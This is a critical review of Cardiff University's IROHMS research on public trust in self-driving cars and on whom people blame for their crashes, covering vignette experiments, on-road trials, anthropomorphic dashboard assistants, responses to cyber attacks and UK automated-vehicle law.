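# IROHMS research on human trust in autonomous systems and AI

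## The centre and how it measures trust

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Human-Machine Systems (IROHMS) is a research centre at Cardiff University in Wales. It brings together engineers, computer scientists and psychologists. The psychologists specialise in human factors, the applied study of how people perform with machines and how to design machines to suit them. Most of their work on trust is about self-driving cars. They study how far passengers and bystanders trust the cars, whom people blame when one crashes, and what might restore trust afterwards. They also work with the aircraft maker Airbus on explanations of AI and on cyber security.

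### Origins, people and money

Cardiff University announced the centre in October 2019. Labmate Online's *Cardiff Centre to Culture Smart Ideas and Industry Partners* (2019) gives its planned cost as £3.5 million, including £1.8 million of EU funds provided through the Welsh Government. The EU money came from the European Regional Development Fund, which the university's *About us* still names as a part-funder. Three existing schools supplied the staff: Engineering, Computer Science and Informatics, and Psychology. Rossi Setchi, a professor of high-value manufacturing, directs the centre.

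Phillip Morgan, of the School of Psychology, leads the research on trust. Qiyuan Zhang and Victoria Marcinkiewicz work in the same school, and Christopher Wallbridge has contributed from computer science. The psychologist Dylan Jones co-wrote many of the papers, some of which appeared after his death. Nearly all of these people also belong to Cardiff's Human Factors Excellence group (HuFEx) and list both affiliations on their papers, so the centre's work is hard to separate from the group's. In practice, "IROHMS research on trust" means this team's papers.

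Much of that research grew out of a project on legal liability in the UK and Japan, *Rule of Law in the Age of AI*. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council and the Japan Science and Technology Agency funded it jointly, and Morgan led the British side. Under both countries' laws, liability falls on human beings, who are assumed to act independently. According to Cardiff University's *Projects*, that assumption fits badly when a person shares a task with a machine whose behaviour influences their judgement. Lawyers, economists and philosophers worked on how to divide liability, anthropologists compared relations between people and robots in the two countries, and psychologists and roboticists ran experiments on trust and blame.

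The centre's name was still in use in 2026. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, January 2026) and *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) both list it as an affiliation, and both teams include Japanese members of the liability project. These affiliations don't show the centre's current budget or staffing. The work also shows signs of moving into newer structures. Wales247 reported that a research hub on AI for "collective intelligence" would draw on IROHMS and HuFEx, with Morgan co-leading its theme on human-centred design.

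### Trust, over-trust and under-trust

The Cardiff papers define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", following a 1995 article by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not they could watch or stop the other. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) note that Mayer and his co-authors did not have machines in mind, but keep two elements of the definition, giving up control and accepting risk. Someone who trusts a self-driving car in this sense hands over the driving and does little or no checking.

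Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), on which the Cardiff papers rely heavily, places trust one step earlier, as an attitude. Beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automatic system and intend to use it, yet leave it off because there is no time to engage it. So a participant in the Cardiff research who picks a number on a scale is reporting an attitude, which leaves open whether the same person would get into the car.

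Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They draw it as a graph, with capability along one axis and trust along the other. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Over-trust, where trust exceeds capability, is above the line, and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is below it. Resolution is their term for how much trust changes when capability does. A person whose trust has poor resolution will give an excellent system and a mediocre one nearly the same rating.

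Their example of over-trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. When its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew trusted it as much as before and did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of under-trust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost much of the benefit. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, gives a similar example of a driver who keeps control even though the automation would drive more safely and efficiently.

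Drivers may need little encouragement to over-trust an automated car. *Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers* (Morgan, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, who gave some drivers an introduction designed to raise their trust in a partly automated car and gave others one designed to lower it. Some drivers in the first group collided with obstacles, but none in the second did.

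A high trust score is therefore not always good. Morgan and colleagues illustrate this with the car industry's scale of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over, and a driver who trusts it deeply may have stopped watching the road when that happens. A Level 5 car handles all conditions alone, so high trust does not carry this risk.

### Why the group also measures blame

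In these studies, blame is a judgement that an agent is at fault for an outcome. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a moral judgement, in which people consider what the agent did, what it intended and whether it could have prevented the harm. People blame machines even though philosophers dispute whether a machine can intend anything. These judgements can affect court cases through juries and influence whether the public keeps using a technology after an accident.

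Blame can also affect later trust. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues describe it as a proxy for accountability, in that people who hold a company or a machine responsible for a failure may be less willing to trust it next time. The success of trust repair (restoring trust after a failure, for instance by explaining or apologising) depends on whether people think the right party was blamed.

Blame and trust ratings are not interchangeable, however. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for both after stories of accidents and near misses. Participants who blamed a self-driving car more tended to trust it less, but the correlations were between −0.31 and −0.49, so either rating accounts for at most a quarter of the variation in the other. Trust, unlike blame, was also related to participants' opinions of self-driving cars before the experiment.

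### Ratings after a story or an animation

Researchers cannot stage real crashes with volunteers aboard, so the group mostly uses vignettes, which are short illustrated stories of invented events. Participants read them online and then judge them.

In one story from the 2023 study, the participant is a passenger in "Vehicle X", which is moving slowly down a street with parked cars on both sides when a child runs out. The vehicle swerves and misses the child. In one version nothing else happens, in another the vehicle hits a parked car and nobody is hurt, and in the third it hits a parked car and the passenger suffers minor injuries. Half of the participants read that an experienced driver with an impeccable safety record is driving, and the other half read that an autonomous system with an equally impeccable record is driving. The rest of the story is identical, so a reliable difference between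 the two groups can be attributed to whether a person or an autonomous system was driving.

Participants then rate, on 11-point scales, how much the driver or system is to blame, how much other parties are to blame, and how much they trust the driver or system to operate safely in future. They also answer questions about details such as the colour of Vehicle X, to check that they were paying attention. In this study they answered about 94% of these correctly.

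Later experiments replace the drawings with animations. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues built theirs in driving-simulator software, recorded the car in fully autonomous mode and embedded the video in an online questionnaire. The method is cheap and lets the team show much the same event to people in Britain and Japan. Its obvious weakness is that a person watching Vehicle X at a desk is not vulnerable to anything it does, and vulnerability is central to the definition of trust.

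### Ratings during a ride: the VENTURER trials

The alternative is to put people in a vehicle and question them as they go. Morgan did this in VENTURER, a project on introducing driverless cars to British roads. The project ran from 2015 to 2018, before IROHMS existed, with funding from the public agency Innovate UK. Its academic base was in Bristol. Morgan was at Cardiff by the time the 2018 paper appeared, but all four of his co-authors were at the University of the West of England (UWE Bristol). Tony Pipe, who led VENTURER's academic side, sits on the Cardiff centre's scientific board, according to Cardiff University's *People*.

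For the 2018 study of T-junctions, Morgan and colleagues recruited 46 licensed drivers aged 22 to 78 and had them driven around the UWE campus in the Wildcat, a converted Land Rover that steered itself with a safety driver on board. The same people also sat in a simulator that reproduced the route, with a Land Rover Evoque facing a 180-degree screen. The same decision-making system controlled both vehicles. It stayed within 20 mph, accepted a gap of four seconds at junctions and always gave way to approaching vehicles. A circuit took about ten minutes and included seven turns at T-junctions, some on an empty road and some with other traffic. After each turn, a researcher asked for a trust rating from 0 (no trust) to 10 (complete trust). The researchers planned three circuits per participant on each platform.

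Trust averaged 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 in the Wildcat. Right turns in Britain cut across a lane of traffic, and on these turns passengers in the Wildcat trusted the vehicle significantly more when it had to wait for someone than when the road was clear. The team had expected turns with other vehicles present to get the lowest ratings. On left turns out of the side road, traffic made no significant difference. Morgan and colleagues suggest that giving way made the turn feel more controlled. But all the circuits ran in the same order, with the empty turn in each pair before the turn with traffic, so part of the rise could be passengers getting used to the ride.

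The sample also included a disproportionate number of enthusiasts, since most participants had answered an advertisement for an earlier study of attitudes to self-driving cars. The general public is warier. In a 2023 Institution of Mechanical Engineers survey, cited by Zhang and colleagues in 2026, about 70% of more than 2,000 UK adults would not have felt comfortable at 70 mph in a car with no human control. That is far more alarming than riding through a campus at 20 mph, so the two results can both be right. Nausea also reduced the numbers, and only 35 of the 46 participants finished all three simulator circuits. One person left the Wildcat trial because they did not feel comfortable, which is arguably better evidence about trust than a rating.

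The second trial also measured trust among people outside the car. For *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022) recruited 134 people aged 18 to 79 who described themselves as mainly drivers, cyclists or pedestrians. The study was published after IROHMS had opened, but UWE Bristol led it and Morgan's listed affiliation was HuFEx. The Wildcat drove over a zebra crossing, overtook a parked car and turned right into a side road, with and without somebody in its way. Drivers rode inside, while cyclists and pedestrians watched from the pavement. Members of the research team acted as the road users it encountered, one pushing a pushchair with a dummy child and one towing a child trailer behind a bicycle. In the simulator, all participants sat in the car. The averages below come from participants who completed at least two circuits.

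| Manoeuvre | Other road user | On the road (95 people) | In the simulator (110 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | None | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Zebra crossing | Pedestrian | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Overtaking a parked car | None | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Overtaking a parked car | Oncoming cyclist | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Right turn into a side road | None | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Right turn into a side road | Pedestrian | 8.0 | 7.9 |
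| Right turn into a side road | Oncoming cyclist | 8.2 | 8.1 |

On the road, trust in the overtaking manoeuvre was half a point higher when the car had to wait for a cyclist. Familiarity is a poor explanation this time, because the version with the cyclist came first on each circuit. This gives the idea that giving way reassures people better support than it had in the T-junction study. But the idea doesn't hold at the zebra crossing, where trust was slightly lower with a pedestrian present. Parkin and colleagues suggest that the pedestrian reminded onlookers of the danger, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

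Neither of these effects appeared in the simulator. The empty zebra crossing, the first event of the session, scored lowest there, apparently because the initial acceleration and noise surprised people. Parkin and colleagues acknowledge that they might have reached different conclusions had they used only the simulator. The same caution applies to any research that relies on simulated driving alone.

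Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians did not differ significantly in trust on any of the seven events. Parkin and colleagues conclude that public messages about autonomous vehicles need not vary by type of road user. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because all but two of the 134 participants held a driving licence, so most of those classed as pedestrians were drivers who mainly walk. For safety and insurance reasons, no participant stepped or cycled in front of the vehicle.

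They also infer from the high scores that there is little need to explain autonomous vehicles to road users. That inference depends on whether the trust was calibrated, meaning that it matched what the vehicle could do. The Wildcat drove a scripted route under close supervision, and neither trial set out to vary its competence. Without a measure of capability to compare with the ratings, 8 out of 10 could be too much trust, too little or about right. People who rate a vehicle that highly may still be mistaken about what it can do, and they would then need an explanation most.

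## Who is blamed when a self-driving car crashes or breaks a rule

### Six accidents and one exception

The 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues used six stories, including the one about the child who runs out between parked cars. In the others, a pedestrian steps into the road, passengers cross in front of a stopped bus, a deer jumps out, a second car pulls out of a junction, and a tree falls. The 206 participants, all UK residents, read each story with all three endings, from near miss to minor injury, so each person judged 18 versions.

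In five of the six stories, participants blamed the autonomous system more than a human driver who did exactly the same thing. The difference was statistically reliable (p = .006) but small. Who was driving explained roughly 4% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.04). The severity of the outcome mattered far more. *The Blame Game* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2021), which first reported some of these results, gave it an η² of 0.40. Participants blamed the system more than the human driver after collisions, but not after near misses.

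The bus story was the exception, with participants blaming the human driver more than the autonomous system (p = .010, η² = 0.03). In this story, Vehicle X drives past a bus that has stopped to let people off, and passengers who were hidden by the bus walk out from in front of it. Across all six stories, participants tended to blame the machine more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .075).

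Zhang and colleagues explain the exception with what they call the capability hypothesis, under which people blame a driver most for failing at what they think that kind of driver is good at. People expect a machine to react faster and more accurately than a human, and they expect a human to be better at reading a situation and anticipating what comes next. Avoiding a deer that appears without warning depends on reactions, so a machine that hits one has failed at its supposed strength. When a bus has stopped, an attentive person can work out that some of the passengers will want to cross, and can slow down before any of them appear. Participants who doubted that a machine could make this inference had less reason to blame it. The competing view, that people hold machines to a higher standard in all situations, can't explain the bus case.

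The team came up with this explanation after seeing the result, so they tested it in a second experiment with 200 participants. Each of four stories had two versions, one with a strong clue to the danger and one with a weak clue. In one story, a pedestrian at the kerb either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away and steps backwards into it. In another, people walk out from in front of either a bus or a lorry. In a third, a child at the roadside either waves or sits reading a book before another child runs across from the opposite side.

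As the hypothesis predicted, participants blamed the machine more when the clues were weak and the human more when the clues were strong. But the evidence for this reversal is thin. The clues had a small effect on the gap in blame between human and machine (p = .032, η² = 0.02), and Zhang and colleagues do not report a separate test of whether the human received reliably more blame when the clues were strong. Whether the event ended in an accident or a near miss had a larger effect on the gap (η² = 0.09). Participants blamed the machine more after accidents and tended to blame the human more after near misses, which the capability hypothesis does not explain.

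In both experiments, participants trusted the human driver more than the self-driving car, even in the bus story and in the stories with strong clues, where the gap narrowed.

### Crossing the line, or refusing to

The emergencies in those stories left the driver little choice. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues is about discretionary actions, non-routine manoeuvres that a driver chooses to make to avoid danger or keep traffic moving. Human drivers often do this, for instance by pulling across a line to let an ambulance through. A car that cannot do it may block the road. In 2023 a self-driving Waymo car in Phoenix did not follow a police officer's instruction to divert around a parade and stopped the traffic behind it.

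The team ran three experiments with nine stories in which a car meets an obstacle, such as a tow truck stopped in the lane, a pedestrian walking into the road, a bin blown into the car's path, or a cyclist holding up traffic. In the first experiment, the car gets round the obstacle by crossing a broken white line, which British drivers may do if it is safe. In the second, it crosses solid double white lines next to a no-overtaking sign, which the stories present as illegal. In the third, it faces the same solid lines and stays in its lane. Each participant read all nine stories with either a human driver or an autonomous system, and with either all bad or all good endings. When the car crossed a line, the bad endings were collisions with minor injuries, such as a crash with a vehicle reversing out of a driveway, and the good endings were near misses.

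All the ratings below are on scales from 0 to 10. The blame columns combine human drivers and autonomous systems.

| What the car did | Participants | Blame, bad ending | Blame, good ending | Trust in the human driver | Trust in the autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed a broken line | 129 | 3.92 | 2.15 | 7.29 | 5.17 |
| Crossed solid double lines | 152 | 5.49 | 2.90 | 6.17 | 3.94 |
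| Stayed behind solid double lines | 171 | 3.54 | 1.52 | 7.40 | 5.60 |

When the car crossed a broken line, participants blamed the machine more than the human only in emergencies, such as the pedestrian stepping out (p = .005). Blame did not differ significantly in less urgent situations, such as passing a cyclist. This only partly fits the capability hypothesis, because if people expect humans to be better at judgement calls, participants should have blamed the human more in the less urgent situations.

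When the car crossed solid lines, participants blamed the machine more than the human driver, whether or not the situation was urgent (averages of 4.54 and 3.86, p = .025, η² = 0.03). Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge a legal manoeuvre by how well the driver carried it out, but an illegal one by whether the driver should have done it at all. Because people expect machines to follow rules, they find it harder to excuse a machine that breaks one.

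If that account is right, people should blame a machine that keeps to the rule less than a human who does the same. The team stated this prediction before the third experiment, but participants again blamed the machine more (p = .012, η² = 0.04), in both urgent and unhurried situations.

### Why neither choice protects the machine

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. The ending explained about 21%, 34% and 30% of the variation in blame in the three experiments, even though it depended on events outside the driver's control. Who was driving never explained more than 4%. Participants seem to have had no settled view on whether a car should cross a solid line. They judged the car more harshly when the story ended badly, whether it had crossed the line or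 stayed put.

This explains why obeying the rule did not protect the machine from blame, but not why participants blamed it more than a human whose story ended the same way. Perhaps people expect a machine to work out which option is safe, whatever the rule says, and so blame it for any bad outcome. This is a guess, because the experiments did not measure what participants expected of the car or which choice they would have preferred.

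The stories may also have increased the bias. Each one told participants what would have happened if the car had chosen differently, and in the bad endings the alternative was always better. After a real crash, the public seldom knows so clearly what the alternative would have led to.

Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the rows of the table to conclude that people prefer cars that obey the rules, even though blame was lower when the car stayed in its lane. Some of the bad outcomes in the third experiment were only traffic jams, which would attract less blame than a collision anyway. The comparison between broken and solid lines is also weak, because the team ran those experiments at different times with different people.

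### One car's crash and trust in all of them

Trust in a self-driving car also depends more than blame does on what people already think of the technology. In the experiment with the six accidents, participants' trust in self-driving technology before they read anything correlated with their later trust in the particular car (0.58 to 0.62), but its correlation with blame was practically zero (−0.05 to 0.07). For human drivers, the correlation between earlier and later trust was much weaker (0.12 to 0.29). The 2026 experiments repeated the pattern for self-driving cars, with correlations of 0.61, 0.44 and 0.44 for trust and no significant correlations for blame.

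People who dislike the technology do not seem to blame a self-driving car more for a given accident, but they trust it less afterwards. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people see human drivers as individuals but self-driving cars as all much the same, so they treat one bad self-driving car as evidence about the rest. If this explanation is right, a crash by one company's car would also reduce trust in its competitors.

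The correlations alone cannot establish that one car's behaviour affects opinions of the technology, because they show opinions of the technology carrying over to one car. The 2026 experiments provide better evidence, since participants who read about autonomous systems rated the technology in general before and after the stories. After reading that crossing a solid line had led to collisions, they were less willing to use a self-driving car (p < .001), but their general trust did not fall significantly. They also became less willing when the car stayed in lane and the outcome was bad, and more willing when it stayed in lane and the outcome was good.

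Some of the changes were for the better. In the experiment with the broken line, average trust in the technology rose from 3.80 to 4.69, and the increase was significant among participants who had read about near misses. They seem to have taken a near miss as a sign that the car could avoid a crash, although safety engineers would often treat it as a warning.

Stories about particular cars can therefore change opinions of the technology. It is still unknown how much a single crash would harm other companies, because these participants read nine incidents in a row and the stories identified the cars only by letter. Some generalising would be reasonable, because cars in one company's fleet may share software, so a fault in one may well be present in the others. There is less reason to assume that a competitor's cars have the same fault.

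### Checks from outside Cardiff

The trust gap in the table is about two points in each experiment, much larger than any difference in blame. It may have little to do with what the cars did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people probably trusted the machine less from the start. They did not ask participants who read about human drivers to rate their trust beforehand, so the size of any starting gap is unknown and can't be subtracted.

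*Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports this reading. It questioned 988 people representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Before hearing of any failure, participants trusted an AI driver 1.8 points less than a human driver on a ten-point scale. After hearing of a failure that had since been fixed, they trusted each about a point less, and still trusted the human more than they had trusted the AI at the start.

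Mei and colleagues also found that participants blamed the AI more than the human in driving, by an average of 0.7 of a point. The Cardiff participants were volunteers from a paid online panel, and 73% of those in the experiment with the six accidents were women. Since a representative sample also blamed the AI more, the choice of participants is probably a smaller problem than the reliance on invented stories and single-question ratings. However, when the AI drove under a human supervisor, participants blamed the human more. The Cardiff findings are about cars that do all the driving, so they should not be extended to cars that a person has to watch over.

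The capability hypothesis has less support. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared simple, complex and novel situations. One novel situation was having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. In the larger of the two studies, with 317 people, participants blamed machines more than humans in both novel and complex situations, although one would expect leniency in novel ones because machines cope poorly with novelty. Participants also thought a mistake slightly more likely from a machine than from a human, which counts against the idea that people blame machines because they expect more of them. But they gave that rating after reading about several crashes, which may have lowered their expectations.

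Zhang and colleagues reply that difficulty is too crude a category, because a situation can be difficult without being hard to foresee. On that reading, both sets of results can be correct, and the two teams agree about illegal line-crossing, where both found that people blamed the machine more. But that reading also leaves the bus story and one small interaction as the main evidence for the hypothesis. Franklin and colleagues, unlike the Cardiff team, also found that prior trust in self-driving cars predicted blame, but it explained less than 3% of the variation.

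Participants in the Cardiff research rated how far "the autonomous system" was to blame, but it is unclear whether they meant the software or the company behind it. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), Pöllänen and colleagues asked 396 people to divide blame among five parties. For fully autonomous cars, participants put little blame on the user and a great deal on the manufacturer and the government.

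### The researchers' advice and British law

Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Zhang and colleagues point out that the public's expectations may influence lawsuits even when they are naive. They recommend public education, training for users and accurate descriptions from manufacturers. They give Tesla's name "Autopilot" as an example of a bad description, because the system needs constant human monitoring.

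Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend that regulators treat legal and illegal discretionary actions separately, with a stronger justification and a wider margin of safety needed before a car breaks a rule. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by contrast, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel "safely" and "legally", where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act therefore does not require perfect obedience, but any infraction gives the minister grounds to suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation without the company's consent. The section that grants this power does not distinguish a careless infraction from one that let an ambulance through, so a good reason would count only if the minister chose to consider it.

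The Act is closer to public opinion on responsibility. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the self-driving test. The Act also protects drivers from being held responsible while the car drives itself, according to the law firm Ashfords in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*. This broadly matches how Pöllänen's participants divided blame between users and manufacturers.

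To counter outcome bias, Zhang and colleagues want formal criteria for judging a car's decisions, and they want the public to understand the reasons for them. The Act requires something similar, a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on the draft statement, proposes to define that standard through behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. It suggests that officials could use the same behaviours to assess collisions, and it calls an expectation of zero collisions unrealistic. In workshops for the government, members of the public also described good driving in terms of behaviour instead of results. The Cardiff experiments suggest that people may still judge by results once they have heard about a crash.

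The government has followed the advice on transparency less closely. Zhang and colleagues want users to be able to see how a car reaches its decisions. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government thought explainability did not need its own principle in the statement. Other parts of the regulations could still cover it.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The part of the Act that covers authorisation had not come into force by mid-June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The UK government's 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations. A separate permit route for driverless taxis opened in May 2026, but *Why London's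 first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that nobody was using it in September. London's first robotaxi service, which offers the British company Wayve's cars through Uber, operates under private hire licences, which require a human driver.

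## Limiting the loss of trust after an accident or a cyber attack

The Cardiff team has tested two ways of limiting the loss of trust after an accident or a cyber attack. In one, the car tells passengers what it is doing during the journey, so that they know its planned actions before an accident happens. The other relies on the company behind the car preparing well for a cyber attack and responding well to one.

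### A talking car and a robot on the dashboard

An informational assistant is a voice, with or without a robot body, that tells passengers what the vehicle is doing. Other teams had found that such an assistant seemed more competent when it had a small humanoid robot body, but nothing went wrong on the journeys they simulated. The Cardiff team wanted to know whether human-like design would still help after a crash.

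*Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles* (Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) is a pilot report on 147 of a planned 300 participants. They watched a 100-second animation shown from the driver's seat of a self-driving car. The car follows a bus along a country lane and into a town. When the bus pulls in at a stop, the car overtakes, and a pedestrian steps out from in front of the bus. The picture freezes, and participants read that the car could not stop in time and that the pedestrian suffered minor injuries.

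The animation had six versions. Half showed a NAO, a humanoid robot with a childlike appearance, which turned its head towards the passenger whenever it spoke. Each version had no dialogue, informational dialogue or conversational dialogue. Informational dialogue described the car in the third person ("Vehicle is still prevented from overtaking"), and conversational dialogue gave the same facts in the first person ("I am still being prevented from overtaking").

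Neither the robot nor the dialogue had a significant effect on trust or blame. Conversational dialogue made the assistant seem warmer and reduced participants' discomfort, while the robot made no difference to either. The team expected effects on blame and on the assistant's perceived competence to emerge with the full sample.

### Few effects in the full study

*“Warning!” Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants* (Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the full study, which contains three experiments with the same six combinations of robot and dialogue. The first used the pilot's script, in which the assistant repeatedly mentions looking for a chance to overtake. Some participants found this pushy, so in the second experiment the assistant said it was not looking to overtake until the bus had stopped. In the third, the car dealt with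 four buses safely before the crash, overtaking two and waiting behind the other two.

The table gives the differences between versions in the ratings after the crash. A dash means that the experiment did not include the measure.

| Measure | Experiment 1 (296 people) | Experiment 2 (199 people) | Experiment 3 (192 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, single question | Varied with dialogue | Higher with the robot | No difference |
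| Trust, 12-question scale | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Trust, 6-question driving scale | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Blame on the car | Lower with informational dialogue than with none | Higher with a silent robot | No difference |
| Blame on the pedestrian | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Perceived risk | – | Lower with the robot | No difference |
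| Competence of the assistant | – | – | No clear difference |
| Warmth of the assistant | – | – | Higher with conversational dialogue than with none |
| Discomfort | – | – | No difference |

The best evidence for the assistant is that blame was lower with informational dialogue than with no dialogue in the first experiment (p = .002). The robot made no difference to blame in that experiment, and conversational dialogue did not reduce it significantly. On the single trust question, trust was higher with informational dialogue than with none, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = .052). Scores on the two longer trust scales did not change in any experiment.

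The advantage of informational dialogue did not reappear in the later experiments, which were smaller and could have missed a modest effect. On the other hand, the paper reports 54 tests of whether the robot, the dialogue or their combination affected a rating given after the crash, not counting competence and the third experiment's risk ratings, which the team analysed across the whole journey. Six of the 54 were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

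Trust in self-driving cars in general and willingness to use one fell in all three experiments, and the type of assistant made no difference. In the first experiment, trust fell from 37 to 29 out of 100, and willingness fell from 37 to 26.

### The pitfalls

Some of the pitfalls in the title come from what people expect of something that looks human. In the second experiment, participants blamed the car most when the robot was present but silent, giving an average blame rating close to 80 out of 100. Wallbridge and colleagues suggest that a silent robot looks broken, and that participants may connect this with the crash. A real robot could fall silent because it malfunctioned or because a passenger switched it off.

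A robot may also seem to have more control than it has. The NAO only provided commentary and had no link to the car's controls, but one participant found it disconcerting that it "took its eyes off the road" to speak. Wallbridge and colleagues think people may have expected the robot to prevent the accident because it had arms and legs and seemed to know the car's plans.

A good record can raise expectations too. In the third experiment, trust rose after each of the four safe encounters and then collapsed after the crash. With conversational dialogue, it fell 13 points further when the robot was present than with a voice alone. By the end, the robot had no advantage on any trust measure.

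All of this happened on a screen, where the robot appeared in a small box in the corner. A robot in a real car might have stronger effects, good or bad.

### Lower blame and calibration

Whether lower blame is a good result depends on how much blame the car deserved. The team designed the crash so that the car could not stop in time, and the pedestrian broke the Highway Code by stepping out. Participants still blamed the car slightly more than the pedestrian. If the car was not at fault, an assistant that reduces blame of the car makes people's judgements more accurate.

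The car may still have been wrong to overtake the bus, even though it could not stop once it was alongside. One participant wrote that when they are behind a school bus, they allow for children running out in front of it. The earlier blame experiments suggested that people expect this kind of anticipation from a human driver but doubt that a machine is capable of it.

The commentary did not help with this question, because it told participants what the car was doing and planning, and a car that drove badly could have given much the same commentary. A useful assistant would reduce blame only when the car was not at fault, and could increase it when the car was. The team used only one kind of crash, so the experiments can't show whether their assistant does this. Until someone tests it with a crash that the car clearly caused, a manufacturer that installs an assistant to reduce blame risks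 encouraging over-trust.

### Staging a cyber attack

The experiments on hacked cars use a similar journey past five buses, but the dashboard malfunctions during the fifth encounter. In *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan, 2023), the speedometer swings between 0 and 100 mph while the car continues at 30, warning icons flash and an alarm sounds. The car does not hit anything, and participants then learn that the malfunction was a cyber attack.

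Before the journey, participants read a review that gave the car star ratings for ten features, such as comfort and safety. The rating for "cyber", the company's readiness for an attack, was low (0.8 out of 5), medium (about 3) or high (4.8). All participants were told that the car met the legal minimum. After the attack, half of them read that the company had followed its continuity plan, isolated the incident, promptly told the authorities and customers, and offered compensation. The other half read that it had done none of this.

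The 2023 experiment had usable data from only 54 participants, although the team had calculated that it needed 163. Trust in the car and the company fell steeply after the attack, before participants knew how the company had responded. At the end, those who had read about a good response trusted the car and the company more than those who had read about a bad one. The readiness rating made no significant difference. The team published a companion paper in the same year, Marcinkiewicz and Morgan (2023), *Trust and Blame in Self-driving Cars Following a Successful Cyber Attack*.

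### How far trust fell, and whom people blamed

Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 163 people in the UK, then ran a revised version with 155 people in the UK and 155 in Japan. The table shows average ratings out of 100. Participants gave the "Before" ratings after reading the review but before the journey.

| Rating | UK, first experiment | UK, second experiment | Japan |
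|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car, before | 80 | 76 | 66 |
| Trust in the car at the end, good response | 44 | 38 | 44 |
| Trust in the car at the end, bad response | 25 | 26 | 28 |
| Trust in the company at the end, good response | 48 | 38 | 48 |
| Trust in the company at the end, bad response | 18 | 20 | 27 |
| Agreement that the company was most to blame, good response | 56 | 57 | 49 |
| Agreement that the company was most to blame, bad response | 70 | 71 | 58 |

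Even after a good response, trust in the car ended far below where it had started. The response affected trust in the company more than trust in the car, which makes sense because the company was the one responding.

The response came after the attack, so it is less clear why a bad one should make the company more to blame for the attack itself. One possible explanation is that participants in the bad-response groups read that the company had no continuity plan, which is a failure of preparation. This gave them good reason to blame it more, but it also means that the experiment did not fully separate readiness from response. The results also do not show how people would divide blame between the company and the hackers, because none of the statements they rated mentioned the hackers.

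The star rating for readiness had weaker effects. In the first experiment, it affected initial trust in the company but not in the car, and by the end it affected neither. Participants ranked "cyber" last of the ten features, and some said they had not understood the word. When the team added short definitions in the second experiment, "cyber" rose to fifth place in both countries, and better ratings increased initial trust in the car and the company. Companies that advertise their security may therefore need to explain what the term covers.

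Marcinkiewicz and colleagues also suggest that a bad response does more harm when a high rating has raised expectations. In the first experiment, people who had read about a high rating and a bad response gave the lowest scores for trusting and using other self-driving cars. But the combined effect was not statistically significant, so the idea remains speculative.

### Differences between Britain and Japan

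The results were broadly similar in the two countries. British participants trusted the car more at the start, but their trust fell further (by 44 points, compared with 30 in Japan), and by the end the two groups did not differ significantly.

The contrast was clearest in the groups that had read about a low readiness rating, where British participants' trust in the company ended at 17 out of 100 and Japanese participants' at 37. The British participants also blamed the company more. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people in Britain's more individualistic culture expect companies to manage risks in advance, and that people in Japan are more tolerant of an organisation's failings, though the study did not measure either attitude.

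A simpler possibility is that Japanese participants paid less attention to star ratings, since they agreed less strongly that highly rated products deserve more trust. However, the readiness rating affected initial trust about equally in both countries, which counts against this explanation.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the two populations as a whole. The team recruited 545 people in Japan and selected the 155 who best matched the British sample in age, gender, trust in self-driving cars and willingness to use them. Matching makes it easier to compare reactions to the attack, but it removes some of the differences that may exist between the countries.

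### The claim that most people would never ride again

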